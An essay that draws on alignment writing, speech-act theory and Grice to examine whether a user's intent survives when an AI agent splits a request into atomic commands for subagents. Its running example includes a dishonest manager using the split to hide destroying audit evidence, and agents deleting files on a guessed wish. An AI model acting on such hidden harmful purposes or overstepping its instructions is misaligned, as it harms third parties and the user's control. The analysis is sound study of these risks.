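# Whether a user's intent survives when a request is split into atomic commands

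## Intent, instructions and atomic commands

AI agents are programs, built on language models, that act on a user's behalf, for example by editing files, sending emails or booking travel. An agent often splits a request into smaller commands, which it may pass to other agents. This raises the question of whether the user's aims and unspoken limits still guide the work. A person with a harmful aim might also use the splitting to hide it. Parts of both problems are older than AI. Philosophers of language have long studied how a request conveys more than its words, and logicians have studied what follows from a command.

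Suppose the manager of a small firm writes to an agent, "Clear out the old project folder before the auditors come on Monday." The agent might turn that sentence into a list:

1. List the files in the folder.
2. Delete the first file, then the second, and so on to the last.
3. Empty the bin.

A manager who wants to tidy the shared drive before visitors arrive could use this list, and so could one who wants to destroy invoices that the auditors would ask about. Both would end up with an empty folder, but they would want different things if something unexpected turned up. For example, if one of the files is the only signed copy of a contract, the first manager wants to keep it, while the second may want it deleted before anything else. The list also leaves out "before the auditors come on Monday", the only words in the request that hint at a reason for it. Other lists of steps are ambiguous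 in the same way, since a sequence of actions rarely fits just one aim.

### What the terms mean

An instruction is what the user's words direct the agent to do, which here is to clear out a folder by a deadline. Intent is what the user wants from the request, including its purpose and the limits the user takes for granted. The purpose is why the user wants the task done, such as to tidy a drive or make an audit fail. The manager who wants a tidy drive also wants nothing irreplaceable to be lost, but didn't mention this limit and probably didn't think of it.

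An atomic command is an instruction for one small action, worded so that the recipient can carry it out without knowing its purpose. "Delete file 14" is atomic. "Delete the drafts nobody needs" is also a short job, but it isn't atomic because the recipient has to know what the firm might need the drafts for. Decomposition means replacing one request with several smaller commands or subtasks. If the request about drafts is decomposed into atomic commands, whoever writes the list has to decide which drafts nobody needs. The people or programs carrying out the list receive any mistake in that decision as an ordinary command.

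### Trying to do what the user wants

Much of the writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, starts from a definition in Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). Under this definition, an AI system A is aligned with its operator H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano called this property intent alignment in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

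The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or skill. Christiano's model is a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, or fail to see that an action has a bad side effect, and still count as aligned. Suppose the assistant buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano calls this aligned behaviour because the assistant is trying to do what H wants and is only mistaken about what that is. (Philosophers would say that the definition holds *de dicto*, of the description "what H wants", and not *de re*, of the particular thing H wants.) An aligned assistant also has to decide when to ask H, based on how much the choice matters to H, how sure it is of its guess and how annoying the question would be, and it can misjudge this.

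By this standard, an agent is aligned but mistaken if it deletes the only copy of the contract because it believes the manager wanted everything gone. An agent with no interest in what the manager wanted would be misaligned even if it happened to spare the contract. Christiano admits that the definition is "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what it means for a machine to try, and "what H wants" is even more troublesome.

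The definition is also harder to apply when a request is split, because it describes one assistant and one operator. The program that deletes file 14 may never have heard from the manager. If H is the agent that sent the command, the program does what H wants by deleting the file, but if H is the manager, the program has almost no information about what H wants. Christiano remarks in passing that talk of alignment may become meaningless when an assistant is too limited to recognise or communicate with H. He is referring to weak systems, but a very capable system that receives one line of text and cannot ask questions is in much the same position. Every agent in a chain can therefore have good motives in Christiano's sense while the chain as a whole destroys the contract. The agents in such a case lack knowledge, which the definition deliberately sets aside. Any claim that splitting harms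 alignment therefore has to be about what the agents do, since their motives may be good.

### Instructions, intentions and what lies beyond them

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six answers to the question of what an AI system should align with. The table lists them, and its last column applies each one to the project folder.

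| Alignment with | The agent does | With the project folder, it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the user tells it to do | deletes every file by Monday |
| Expressed intentions | what the user intends it to do | spares the contract for the tidy manager, and erases the invoices thoroughly for the dishonest one |
| Revealed preferences | what the user's behaviour suggests the user prefers | keeps the files the manager still opens |
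| Informed preferences | what the user would want if rational and informed | keeps a file the manager has forgotten but would miss |
| Interests | what is objectively best for the user | refuses to delete the invoices, because discovery would ruin the manager |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | leaves the evidence for the auditors |

Almost nobody defends a strict reading of the first row. Gabriel cites King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, and an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to score points by circling endlessly and never finished the race. Gabriel calls the difference between what people say and what they mean the "instruction-intention gap". He argues that closing it may take a full model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that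 let people understand what a phrase implies. Decomposition makes this harder because every handover creates a new gap. Even if an agent understands the manager perfectly, the command it then writes, such as "delete file 14", is a new instruction with its own gap.

In a footnote, Gabriel draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that intentions belong to larger plans, which are usually partial, with details filled in later. The tidy manager may not have thought about a signed contract, and would form the wish to keep it only when somebody found it and asked. If so, even a perfect transcript of the manager's thoughts on Friday afternoon would not give the executing program enough guidance, and it would also need a way to ask the manager.

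The rows below intentions are appealing because what people want can be misguided. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats Gabriel's list and warns that preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive". Adaptive preferences are those of people who have come to want less because they have had little. Harmful preferences matter most here. Gabriel points out that a user can intend to do something unethical, and concludes that there may be reasons to limit the role of intentions however well a machine follows them. An agent that understood the dishonest manager and cared only about serving that manager would take special care to empty the bin. An agent therefore needs to know the user's purpose both to do the job properly and to decide whether to do it at all, and a bare list of deletions doesn't include that purpose.

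### The layers of a request

The companies that build the leading models have written their own accounts of what a user wants. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, describe how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses the document in training. They tell Claude to attend to several things in a request:

- Immediate desires are the specific outcomes the person wants from this exchange, read "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from. Someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want new content.
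- Final goals are the deeper motives behind the request. A user who asks for one bug fix presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them.
- Background desiderata are standards the answer should meet although nobody states them, such as staying in the programming language the user already uses.

The list goes on to the user's autonomy, meaning the right to make decisions within their own purview, and to their wellbeing.

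For the tidy manager, the immediate desire is an empty folder, or perhaps a folder without the junk, by Monday. The final goal is an orderly drive. The background desiderata include keeping sole copies and leaving the neighbouring folders alone. The three-step list includes only a version of the immediate desire. An agent could recover the final goal by asking the manager for it and writing the answer above the list. Background desiderata are harder to recover because, as Askell and colleagues describe them, a user might leave them out even when spelling out final goals. Somebody has to supply them from general knowledge of how offices work, when they matter.

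OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to respect "the letter and spirit of instructions" and to consider the underlying intent, the context and people's plausible unstated goals (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record further revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. Both entries mention small edits elsewhere in the document, but neither lists a change to this passage. The passage doesn't name layers as Anthropic's does, and it puts more weight on restraint. The assistant may think about the user's long-term goals, but it must not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest how to approach the colleague but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

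Two of OpenAI's examples resemble the project folder case. In one, an assistant asked to "clean up my desktop" deletes all the files, which the Spec lists as misunderstanding the task. In the other, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead so the user can recover them. That reply follows a general rule that an assistant taking actions in the world should keep the expected harm from irreversible mistakes low when the user's goals are unclear. An agent that followed this rule would archive the project files instead of deleting them. It would do so for either manager, which protects the honest one from an accident and, as a side effect, preserves the evidence against the other.

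Both documents set out what their companies want, and both companies concede that their models sometimes fall short of it.

### Why agents split requests, and who does the splitting

Some splitting is unavoidable because a language model acts on a computer by calling tools, which are programs that each do one specific thing. A tool for deleting files typically takes a file name but not the reason for the deletion. Every request that changes anything ends in such calls. Developers also have practical reasons to divide work earlier. Several agents can work at once, a cheaper model can take the simple parts, and a long job may involve more text than a single model can handle. Dividing work can also improve security, since an agent with access to one folder can do less damage than an agent with access to the whole drive.

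The orchestrator is the agent that splits the request and assigns the parts. An executor is an agent that carries out an assigned part, often without seeing the original request. A single agent can do both jobs, in which case it can still read the manager's sentence when it reaches file 14. If the agents are separate, the executor knows only what the orchestrator passed on about the request.

Askell and colleagues write that when Claude sends instructions to subagents that are also copies of Claude, the orchestrating copy acts as their user or their operator, the term for a business or individual that builds a product on Claude. The orchestrator treats whatever the subagents send back as information, not as instructions. An executor that finds the contract can therefore report it, and the orchestrator decides what to do. But under this rule the executor takes its instructions from another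 program, so it can find the manager's immediate desires, final goals and background desiderata behind "delete file 14" only if the orchestrator has passed them down.

According to the same document, Claude should follow an operator's unexplained instructions when there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. Its example is an airline that tells its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather. A new employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and would comply. Claude should give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. This advice is sensible when Claude can see the whole job and its context, but splitting a request can hide the potential for harm from the executor. An instruction to delete one old file, for example, looks harmless on its own.

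OpenAI handles delegation through what it calls a scope of autonomy, an understanding between user and assistant about which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. An assistant that delegates must make sure that its sub-agents, and their sub-agents in turn, stay within the same scope and obey any order to stop. The Model Spec sketches a record with fields for permitted tools, constraints on those tools, a deadline and a maximum cost, plus free text for further details. Such a record passes written limits down the chain well, but it has no field for the purpose, which would have to go into the free text. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), even an assistant in direct conversation "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use", because it can rely only on what it observes in the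 current interaction, which for an executor may be a single command.

### What it would mean for intent to survive

People who ask whether the manager's intent survives the splitting may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean that the commands together still contain the intent. They do if somebody has written the purpose and limits into them, for instance by adding a command to set aside any file that has no copy elsewhere. In the tidy manager's case, the original three-step list does not contain the intent, because following it exactly destroys the contract.

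They may mean that a reader of all the commands could recover the intent, even though no command states it. Someone who sees the deletions alongside commands to relabel the shelves and book a meeting room will guess that the firm is preparing for visitors. If the next command removes the same invoices from the backup server, the reader will guess differently. How much a reader recovers depends on what they already know about the firm and whether anyone can see all the commands at once.

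Or they may mean that each executor acts on the intent. The executor assigned file 14, for example, would notice a signature, leave the file where it is and report back. If each executor receives only its own command, it's possible that none of them acts on the intent, even when the full set of commands contains all of it. An executor can also act on an intent that appears nowhere in the commands, for example by checking before it destroys anything that looks like an original.

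Two claims about decomposition recur in the research. The loss claim is that decomposition loses intent that aligned behaviour depends on, and the concealment claim is that it makes a harmful purpose easier to hide. The first concerns users like the tidy manager, who would gladly explain the request to any executor that asked, while the second concerns users like the dishonest manager, who would lie. A remedy for loss may therefore do nothing about concealment. If the orchestrator attaches "we are tidying up for visitors" to every command, the tidy manager's executors have some context for their commands, but the dishonest manager can supply the same words.

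## Indirect requests: asking for one thing by saying another

The manager in the project folder example gave an instruction, but people often ask for things less directly. The same manager might have written "Do we still need the old project folder?" or "The shared drive is a mess." Neither sentence tells anyone to delete anything, but an assistant who knew that the auditors were coming might start clearing the folder after reading either. Philosophers call it an indirect speech act when someone performs one act, such as making a request, by performing another, such as asking a question. An orchestrator can't split an indirect request into commands until it has decided that the user is making a request, and what the request is.

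### Words and acts

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin separated what people say from what they do by saying it. As Sadock explains in *Speech Acts*, Austin distinguished three kinds of act. A locutionary act is uttering words with a certain meaning. An illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as requesting, warning or promising. A perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by uttering them, such as persuading or alarming someone. In Austin's example, a man says "Shoot her!" He utters the words with their usual meaning, and a transcript would contain only those words. He also urges the hearer to shoot, and may persuade the hearer to do it.

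The form of a sentence is a weak guide to the illocutionary act, which is what the speaker does in saying it. In *Indirect Speech Acts*, Ruytenbeek applies Austin's distinction between the words and the act to "You can close the window". A speaker can use this sentence to assert that the hearer is able to close the window, or to ask them to close it. "It's cold in here" can make the same request without mentioning the window.

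The philosopher John Searle tried to explain how hearers cope with this in *Expression and Meaning* (1979). In the cases that interested Searle, the speaker means what the sentence says and also means something more. Someone who says "I want you to do it" states a wish and, by stating it, makes a request. The hearer has to establish that the speaker has some further point and then find out what it is, as a review of the book in the London Review of Books describes the theory. Searle's best-known example is "Can you pass the salt?", which is literally a question about the hearer's abilities. In a slightly shortened form, Searle's reconstruction of the hearer's reasoning runs like this:

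1. The speaker has asked whether I am able to pass the salt.
2. The speaker is presumably cooperating in the conversation, so the question has some point.
3. We are at dinner, where nobody has a reason to study my ability to pass salt, and the speaker must already know that I can.
4. The speaker is therefore probably after something other than an answer.
5. A request for an action makes sense only if the hearer is able to do it, so the speaker has asked about a condition for requesting the salt.
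6. People at dinner often want salt and pass it to each other.
7. I can see no other likely point, so the speaker is probably asking me to pass the salt.

Searle did not think that diners consciously go through these steps. The list sets out what the hearer relies on, and much of it comes from outside the sentence. A physiotherapist who asks a patient with an injured shoulder the same question may just want to know the answer. The hearer's conclusion is also only probable, even for a sentence this familiar.

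Some theorists think hearers need less reasoning to understand familiar forms. The linguist Jerrold Sadock proposed in 1974 that "Can you close the window?" is ambiguous and that one of its meanings is a request. Ruytenbeek doubts that this explanation extends much beyond "can" and "will". Bach and Harnish, in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts* (1979), hold that the hearer still makes an inference, but a short one, "compressed by precedent". People have heard "Can you" introduce so many requests that they skip most of the steps. Precedent helps less with "The shared drive is a mess", which people use to complain, apologise or explain a delay as well as to ask for help.

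### Working out the speaker's plan

Searle's reconstruction covers one sentence. Computer scientists who wanted programs to understand indirect requests needed rules that would cover many. Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), based theirs on five hypotheses:

1. People who use language are rational agents pursuing goals, and some of those goals are to change what other people believe or want.
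2. Rational agents can often tell what others are doing and what they are trying to achieve. Being helpful involves adopting another person's goal and trying to bring it about.
3. To perform a speech act, a speaker must intend the hearer to recognise the speaker's intention, and must think the hearer is likely to manage it.
4. People know all this about each other, so a speaker can intend the hearer to infer the speaker's goals as well as the literal act.
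5. A speaker can therefore perform one speech act by performing another, if the speaker intends the hearer to get from one to the other by being helpful.

Helpfulness in this sense doesn't depend on speech acts. When a customer asks "Where are the steaks?" and the shop assistant replies "How many do you want?", the assistant has inferred that the customer wants steaks and adopted the goal of providing them, even though the customer may have planned to fetch them alone.

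Perrault and Allen turned these hypotheses into rules of plan inference, which take a hearer from something the speaker wants to something else the speaker plausibly wants. One of them is the action-effect rule. If S is the hearer, A is the speaker, and Y is an effect of action X, the rule is:

Believes(S, Wants(A, X)) ⇒ Believes(S, Wants(A, Y))

In words, if a hearer believes that the speaker wants an action done, the hearer can plausibly conclude that the speaker wants the action's effects. The arrow means that the conclusion is reasonable but not proven.

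Suppose a traveller asks a station clerk, "Do you know when the train leaves?" Taken literally, the question means that the traveller wants the clerk to say yes or no. The effect of either answer is that the traveller learns whether the clerk knows the departure time, so by the action-effect rule the traveller plausibly wants to learn that. Another rule says that someone who wants to know whether a thing is true may want it to be true, so the traveller plausibly wants the clerk to know the time. The clerk must know the time to tell it, so the traveller plausibly wants the clerk to tell it. Applying the action-effect rule again, the clerk concludes that the traveller wants to know when the train leaves.

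Allen wrote a program that reasoned this way and tested it as a simulated information clerk at a railway station. The program identified the speech acts in simple English sentences. It could interpret "I want to know when the train leaves", "Can you tell me when the train leaves?" and several similar sentences as requests for the same departure time. Because many chains of inference are usually possible, the program scored them using rules such as marking down any plan that would achieve only what the speaker already had. If the salt is plainly in front of the hearer, a speaker who asks "Do you have the salt?" would learn nothing from the answer, so the program looked for a further aim.

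A clerk who tells the traveller the time may only be guessing. The traveller asked a yes-or-no question, and the clerk worked out that the traveller would probably like the time and offered it. But the traveller may have meant the clerk to work this out, and in that case the traveller requested the time. Perrault and Allen represent a goal that the hearer guesses as Believes(S, Wants(A, X)). They represent a goal that the speaker meant the hearer to recognise with one more layer:

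Believes(S, Wants(A, Believes(S, Wants(A, X))))

Here the clerk believes that the traveller wants the clerk to realise that the traveller wants X. The traveller hears the same departure time in both cases, but asked for it only in the second. The program gave priority to the reading with the extra layer when it led to a single sensible plan. When it led to several incompatible plans, the program fell back on simpler readings, because a speaker could not have counted on the hearer to pick the right plan.

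This approach explains some facts that lists of request forms don't. "Do you want to pass the salt?" can be a request, but "Does he want to pass the salt?" normally can't, because the answer would bring the speaker no closer to having the hearer pass it. Perrault and Allen admitted that their rules were too strong. "Can you reach the salt?" is normally a request and "Are you able to reach the salt?" normally isn't, but the rules treat the two alike. Expectations can also override the rules. An employer who asks each job candidate "Can you write a sort/merge program?" isn't requesting a program. The railway station suited the method because people come to an information desk with few kinds of goal. An agent with access to a firm's whole shared drive has to consider far more goals the user might have.

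### Clark's telephone experiments

The psychologist Herbert Clark also thought that hearers rely on the speaker's goals and plans, and he tested how people respond to indirect requests in phone calls to businesses. *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979) reports five experiments with 950 merchants in the San Francisco area. A friendly-sounding caller rang each business once, asked one question, and wrote down the reply word for word. Clark then counted how many merchants answered the literal question, how many gave the information the caller might be indirectly requesting, and how many did both.

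The wording of a request made a large difference to how people answered it. When a caller asked 30 shops "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?", nobody said "yes" first, and nearly all just gave the time. When the caller asked another 30 "Do you close before seven tonight?", 13% gave only a yes or no, 57% gave a yes or no and then the closing time, and 27% gave only the time. In an experiment with bank clerks, 16% answered the literal question when it began "Can you tell me", compared with 35% when it began "Are you able to tell me". People therefore notice a difference in wording that Perrault and Allen's rules did not account for.

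In experiment 4, Clark kept the question the same and changed the reason for asking it. The caller asked 100 liquor merchants, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" (A fifth is a bottle holding a fifth of a gallon.) Half of them first heard "I want to buy some bourbon", and the other half heard "I've got $5 to spend". Excluding a few replies that fitted no category, 50% of the merchants in the bourbon group answered the literal question, compared with 67% in the five-dollar group. A caller with only five dollars needs to know whether the bottle costs more than that. The difference was in the direction Clark predicted, but the evidence is thin, because it is significant at the usual 5% level only if the test counts differences in that direction alone.

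Experiment 5 produced much larger differences. The caller asked 200 restaurants in and around Palo Alto whether they accepted credit cards, using each of four wordings with 50 restaurants. The table covers the restaurants that could truthfully say yes. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding and one reply that Clark could not classify.

| "Do you accept ..." | Restaurants | Only said yes | Said yes and listed their cards | Only listed their cards |
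|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master Charge cards? | 32 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| American Express cards? | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| credit cards? | 45 | 44% | 38% | 16% |
| any kinds of credit cards? | 39 | 10% | 56% | 33% |

The share of restaurants that listed their cards ranged from 0% to 89%, although the questions differed by only a few words. Clark attributes this to the people who answered working out the caller's plan. A caller who asks about Master Charge probably owns that card, so "yes" is enough. A caller who asks about "any kinds of credit cards" probably owns several but not all, and needs the list to see whether the restaurant accepts one of them.

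Some replies make sense only if restaurant staff were thinking about why the caller had phoned. Of the 16 restaurants that took no cards and were asked one of the two general questions, 38% also mentioned personal cheques, which the caller had not asked about. None of the restaurants that accepted cards mentioned cheques. At another restaurant, the person who answered confirmed that it took credit cards and added, "But tonight we are closed."

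But Clark measured replies, not the reasoning behind them. A restaurateur may have thought about which cards the caller might carry, or may have learned from hundreds of earlier calls that people who say "any kinds of" want a list. Bach and Harnish's idea that precedent compresses inference would fit the table about as well as Clark's account. The remarks about cheques and closing are harder to explain by habit alone, but only a few people made them.

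### Whether there is a request at all

Rod Bertolet argued in 1994 that there are no indirect speech acts. On this view, "Can you pass the salt?" is only a question, even though it functions as a request. McGowan and colleagues (2009) reply in *On Indirect Speech Acts and Linguistic Communication* that there is good reason to accept indirect speech acts, based on Searle's theory and on how communication works. They use Paul Grice's point that a speaker who is communicating intends the hearer to recognise the speaker's intention. Someone who pretends to be rich to impress Sally will probably fail if she recognises that intention. But a diner who asks about the salt wants the hearer to recognise the purpose of the question, which is a reason to count it as a request and not merely as a way of getting salt.

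Clark's evidence from merchants can't settle this dispute, because Bertolet agrees that such questions work as requests. But the dispute does affect who is responsible for the result. If a manager who asks "Do we still need the old project folder?" is also making a request, an agent that deletes the folder has done what the manager asked. Otherwise, the agent has acted on its own initiative. Both sides accept that the literal sentence is a question, so on either view an agent can't find the request from the words alone.

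### Tests of language models

Orsini and Brunato, in *Direct and Indirect Interpretations of Speech Acts* (2025), tested whether language models interpret such utterances as people do. They wrote 100 short scenarios in Italian, each ending in a remark by one of two characters. In 40 scenarios, the remark has no standard indirect use. For example, Margherita asks where her phone is, and Fausto replies by asking whether she heard ringing from the kitchen earlier. The other 60 scenarios form 30 pairs, each using the same familiar phrase in two contexts. In one pair, the characters are going out to eat and Fausto asks, "Can you drive?" In one version he is tired, which suggests that he is asking Margherita to drive. In the other she has a headache, which suggests that he wants to know whether she is fit to drive.

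People and models rated how plausible four interpretations of each remark were, from 1 to 5. One interpretation was indirect, one was literal and two were distractors. The 21 Italian speakers who took part gave these average ratings:

| Scenario | Indirect reading | Literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar phrase, context favours the indirect reading | 4.64 | 2.57 |
| Same phrase, context favours the literal reading | 3.60 | 3.58 |
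| No familiar phrase | 4.22 | 3.33 |

The models did relatively well with familiar phrases, but their performance on less familiar ones depended more on their size and capacity. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current systems may well do better. The test is easier than an agent's job in one respect, because it supplies the candidate interpretations, while an agent has to think of them itself and then decide whether to act.

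The human ratings matter more for splitting requests. When the context was meant to favour the literal reading, people found the reading as a request just as plausible. This may partly reflect how Orsini and Brunato wrote the scenarios, because someone who asks whether a companion with a headache can drive probably also hopes that she will. But questions with both meanings are common outside experiments too. Many indirect requests may have no single correct reading for an orchestrator to write down, however capable it is.

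### Turning an indirect request into a direct command

Suppose the manager writes "Do we still need the old project folder?" and the orchestrator sends an executor the command "Delete the old project folder." The orchestrator has interpreted the question as a request for deletion. The executor receives the same command whether the manager meant to request deletion, the orchestrator guessed that the manager would like it, or the orchestrator misread a simple question. Neither the executor nor anyone who later reads only the commands can check which of these happened.

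Perrault and Allen's distinction between a guessed goal and an intended one matters because the Model Spec limits the pursuit of unstated goals. If the manager meant the agent to recognise a request, the agent has some claim to be following instructions. If the agent merely inferred a wish, it has a reason to offer to clear the folder but not to clear it. The word "delete" in a command does not show whether the manager made a request or the agent guessed. Keeping the manager's sentence beside the command would let a reader question the interpretation, though the reader might still not know the circumstances that supported it. Clark lists six kinds of information that hearers use to interpret indirect requests, and two of them, the implausibility of the literal meaning and the speaker's likely plans, depend on the situation as well as the words.

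An orchestrator can safely translate many indirect requests into commands. Clark compared eight requests of the form "Can you tell me" or "Could you tell me", and all but one of the 363 people who heard them took them as requests. An orchestrator that turns "Can you delete file 14?" into "Delete file 14" is therefore unlikely to be wrong that the user is making a request, and the plain command may keep the executor from misunderstanding it. But even a correct translation can leave out some of what the original wording conveyed.

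An indirect request gives the hearer a way to decline. Clark notes that a friend who hears "Can you loan me $100?" can say "Sorry, I can't" without openly refusing. Hints leave even more room. Someone who asks "What did you think of *Vanity Fair*?" may be hinting that the hearer should return the book to the library, but the hearer can just talk about the novel. Rewriting the hint as "Return the book" removes that freedom. A program doesn't need the courtesy, but it can use the indirect phrasing to judge how much the user wants the thing done. A user who only hinted may not want the agent to go to much trouble or do anything irreversible.

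A translation can also drop a condition. Someone who asks a person reading a newspaper "Can you tell me the square root of 10?" wants the answer if that person knows it, but probably doesn't want them to go and look for a calculator. Clark argues that the question about credit cards contained two requests. The caller was asking which cards the restaurant took if it took any, and how else to pay if it took none. "List the credit cards you accept" covers only the first case. An executor that followed this command at a restaurant that took no cards would return an empty list and might never mention cheques.

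The reason for asking is just as easy to lose. An orchestrator could reasonably turn the five-dollar caller's words into "Find the price of a fifth of Jim Beam." An executor could follow this command perfectly and report $5.59. A shopkeeper who had heard about the five dollars could add that a smaller bottle would fit the budget.

A command may not show whose wish it expresses. Perrault and Allen discuss the sentence "John asked me to ask you to leave." The speaker may be asking the hearer to leave, telling the hearer that John wants this, or reporting what John did. If the sentence is reduced to the command "Leave," only the request remains, and the hearer can no longer tell whether to take an objection to John or to the speaker.

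Finally, a direct command doesn't show how sure the interpreter was. Clark thought that most merchants were unsure whether the caller wanted more than a yes or no, and many covered both possibilities with little effort by saying something like "Yes, we close at six." An orchestrator that is unsure whether the manager wants an answer or an empty folder can't cover both possibilities as easily by deleting the files, but it can ask the manager before it writes the command.

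## What a request conveys without saying it

A direct command can also convey more than its words. If the manager writes "Delete the drafts", most people would understand that the final versions should stay, although the sentence doesn't mention them. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice introduced the word implicature for what a speaker conveys without saying it. In his opening example, A asks how a friend is getting on in a job at a bank, and B replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. A may well conclude that B thinks the friend could be tempted to steal, though B hasn't said so.

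### Grice's maxims

Grice's explanation starts from the idea that people in a conversation usually share some purpose. Each expects the other to contribute what "the accepted purpose or direction of the talk exchange" requires. Grice called this the cooperative principle and sorted the more specific expectations, which he called maxims, into four groups:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
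- Quality: don't say what you believe is false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Suppose a driver beside a stopped car says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by replies "There is a garage round the corner." The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver concludes that it may be open and have petrol to sell.

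Grice stated his maxims for exchanges of information, and a command is neither true nor false. But he said his scheme needed widening to cover "influencing or directing the actions of others", and pointed out that people who work together have expectations similar to the maxims. A mechanic who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Many definitions of implicature still cover only statements. Applying the term to requests requires a wider use, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature* attributes to Braun and which includes what people convey by asking questions and giving orders.

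### What each maxim adds to a request

Quantity explains why the final versions stay. Geurts and van Tiel (2013), in *Embedded scalars*, set out the reasoning behind such inferences for statements. Adapted to the drafts, with M for the manager, it runs:

1. If M wanted the agent to delete the final versions too, M would have asked for that. M didn't, so ¬Wants(M, delete the final versions).
2. M presumably has a view on the final versions, and wants the agent either to delete them or to keep them.
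3. Therefore Wants(M, keep the final versions).

The symbol ¬ means "not". The conclusion depends on step 2, which is easy to overlook. A manager who had never thought about the final versions would have no desire for the agent to delete them, but no desire for it to keep them either. In *Scalar Implicatures and Their Interface with Grammar*, Chierchia (2017) calls a speaker who does have a view on such a matter "opinionated".

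Grice's maxim of Quality needs some adapting to fit requests. His counterpart for joint work is that contributions should be genuine, so a cook who needs sugar shouldn't be given salt. Someone who sincerely says "Delete the drafts" conveys that they want this done and have some grounds for thinking that nobody needs the drafts. The hearer will usually assume that somebody has checked whether anyone does.

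Under Grice's maxim of Relation, hearers expect a deadline to be relevant, so "Delete the drafts by five on Friday" suggests that something happens then. "Before the auditors come on Monday" suggests more, because the manager would have had little reason to mention the auditors if the folder had nothing to do with their visit. Hearers often use such clues to a speaker's reasons, as restaurant staff did in Clark's credit-card experiment. But hearers can't tell from the clue alone what the connection is. Grice observed that several explanations may make a remark cooperative, and that an implicature is indeterminate when the list of explanations is open. Here, the manager may want a tidy drive for the visitors or may want the invoices out of their sight.

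Manner covers the order in which people mention things. "Copy the contract and clear the folder" suggests copying first, though "and" doesn't strictly mean "and then".

### Three tests for an implicature

According to Grice, a hearer may grasp a conversational implicature at once, but must also be able to work it out by an argument from the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge. The three steps about the final versions are such an argument.

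A speaker can also cancel an implicature. "Delete the drafts" suggests that the final versions should stay, but the speaker can add "and the final versions too" without contradicting the request. Adding "but leave all the drafts where they are" would contradict it. Circumstances can cancel an implicature too. If the firm has to erase the whole project and a colleague is already deleting the final versions, "Delete the drafts" no longer suggests that the final versions should stay.

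Finally, an implicature usually survives rewording. "Get rid of the drafts" and "The drafts can go" convey the same thing about the final versions. Grice made an exception for implicatures that depend on Manner. "Clear the folder and copy the contract" asks for the same two actions as before, but suggests doing them in an order that would destroy the contract.

Bottyan argues that cancellability is the only one of the six features Grice listed that works as a practical test. It also causes the most trouble of the six when someone tries to turn implicatures into written commands.

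### What splitting removes

The manager wrote "Clear out the old project folder before the auditors come on Monday", and the orchestrator turned this into commands to list the files, delete each one and empty the bin. One executor received the command "Delete file 14".

This executor can't infer that the job is connected to the auditors. If the orchestrator adds a deadline of nine on Monday, the executor knows when the job must be done but not why. The executor also doesn't see the word "old". The manager may have used it only to identify the folder, but it also suggested that the contents could be deleted because they were out of date. If somebody edited file 14 this morning, an assistant who had read the manager's sentence would have a reason to stop and ask, but an executor that had read only "Delete file 14" would have no reason to find the edit odd.

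"Delete the drafts" also loses information when it is split into commands to delete particular files. Suppose file 14 is a final version that somebody saved under the wrong name. An executor told to delete drafts could open the file and notice the mismatch, but one told only to delete file 14 has no description to check the file against. If the orchestrator gives "Copy the contract" to one executor and "Clear the folder" to another, neither command specifies that the copying should come first.

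An implicature that survives rewording may not survive splitting. A reworded request still gives one hearer everything the speaker asked for, but after a split, each executor has only a piece and can infer only what follows from that piece and whatever else it knows.

### What splitting adds

Executors also draw inferences from the commands they do receive, and some of these inferences have no basis in the original request.

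A list of steps implies that it is complete. Chierchia notes that people normally take the answer to a question as exhaustive. If someone asks which files to delete and hears "14 and 15", they will leave the others alone. A list of steps answers the question of what needs doing, so an agent that reads the orchestrator's list may conclude that nobody wants a backup, a search for sole copies or a report at the end. The manager's one-line request didn't suggest this, because nobody expects a request that short to mention backups. The more detail a list contains, the more deliberate an omission looks. In a similar example from Grice, someone says that X went into a house and found a tortoise inside the front door. Hearers assume that the house wasn't X's own, because the speaker would normally have said if it was.

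The inference from the list often goes wrong by assuming that the orchestrator had a view about what it left out. The orchestrator may not have asked for a backup because it never considered one, rather than because it decided against one.

Extra detail can also mislead. Grice warned that hearers given more information than they need may think the excess has some particular point. The orchestrator may have added "Empty the bin" only because clearing out a folder often ends that way, but an executor could reasonably infer that somebody wants to make the files unrecoverable, which fits the dishonest manager better than the tidy one.

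"Delete file 14" also suggests that somebody has looked at the file and decided it can go, but the manager was thinking of a folder, and the orchestrator copied a list of file names. Perhaps nobody has opened the file for years.

### Whole utterances or single clauses

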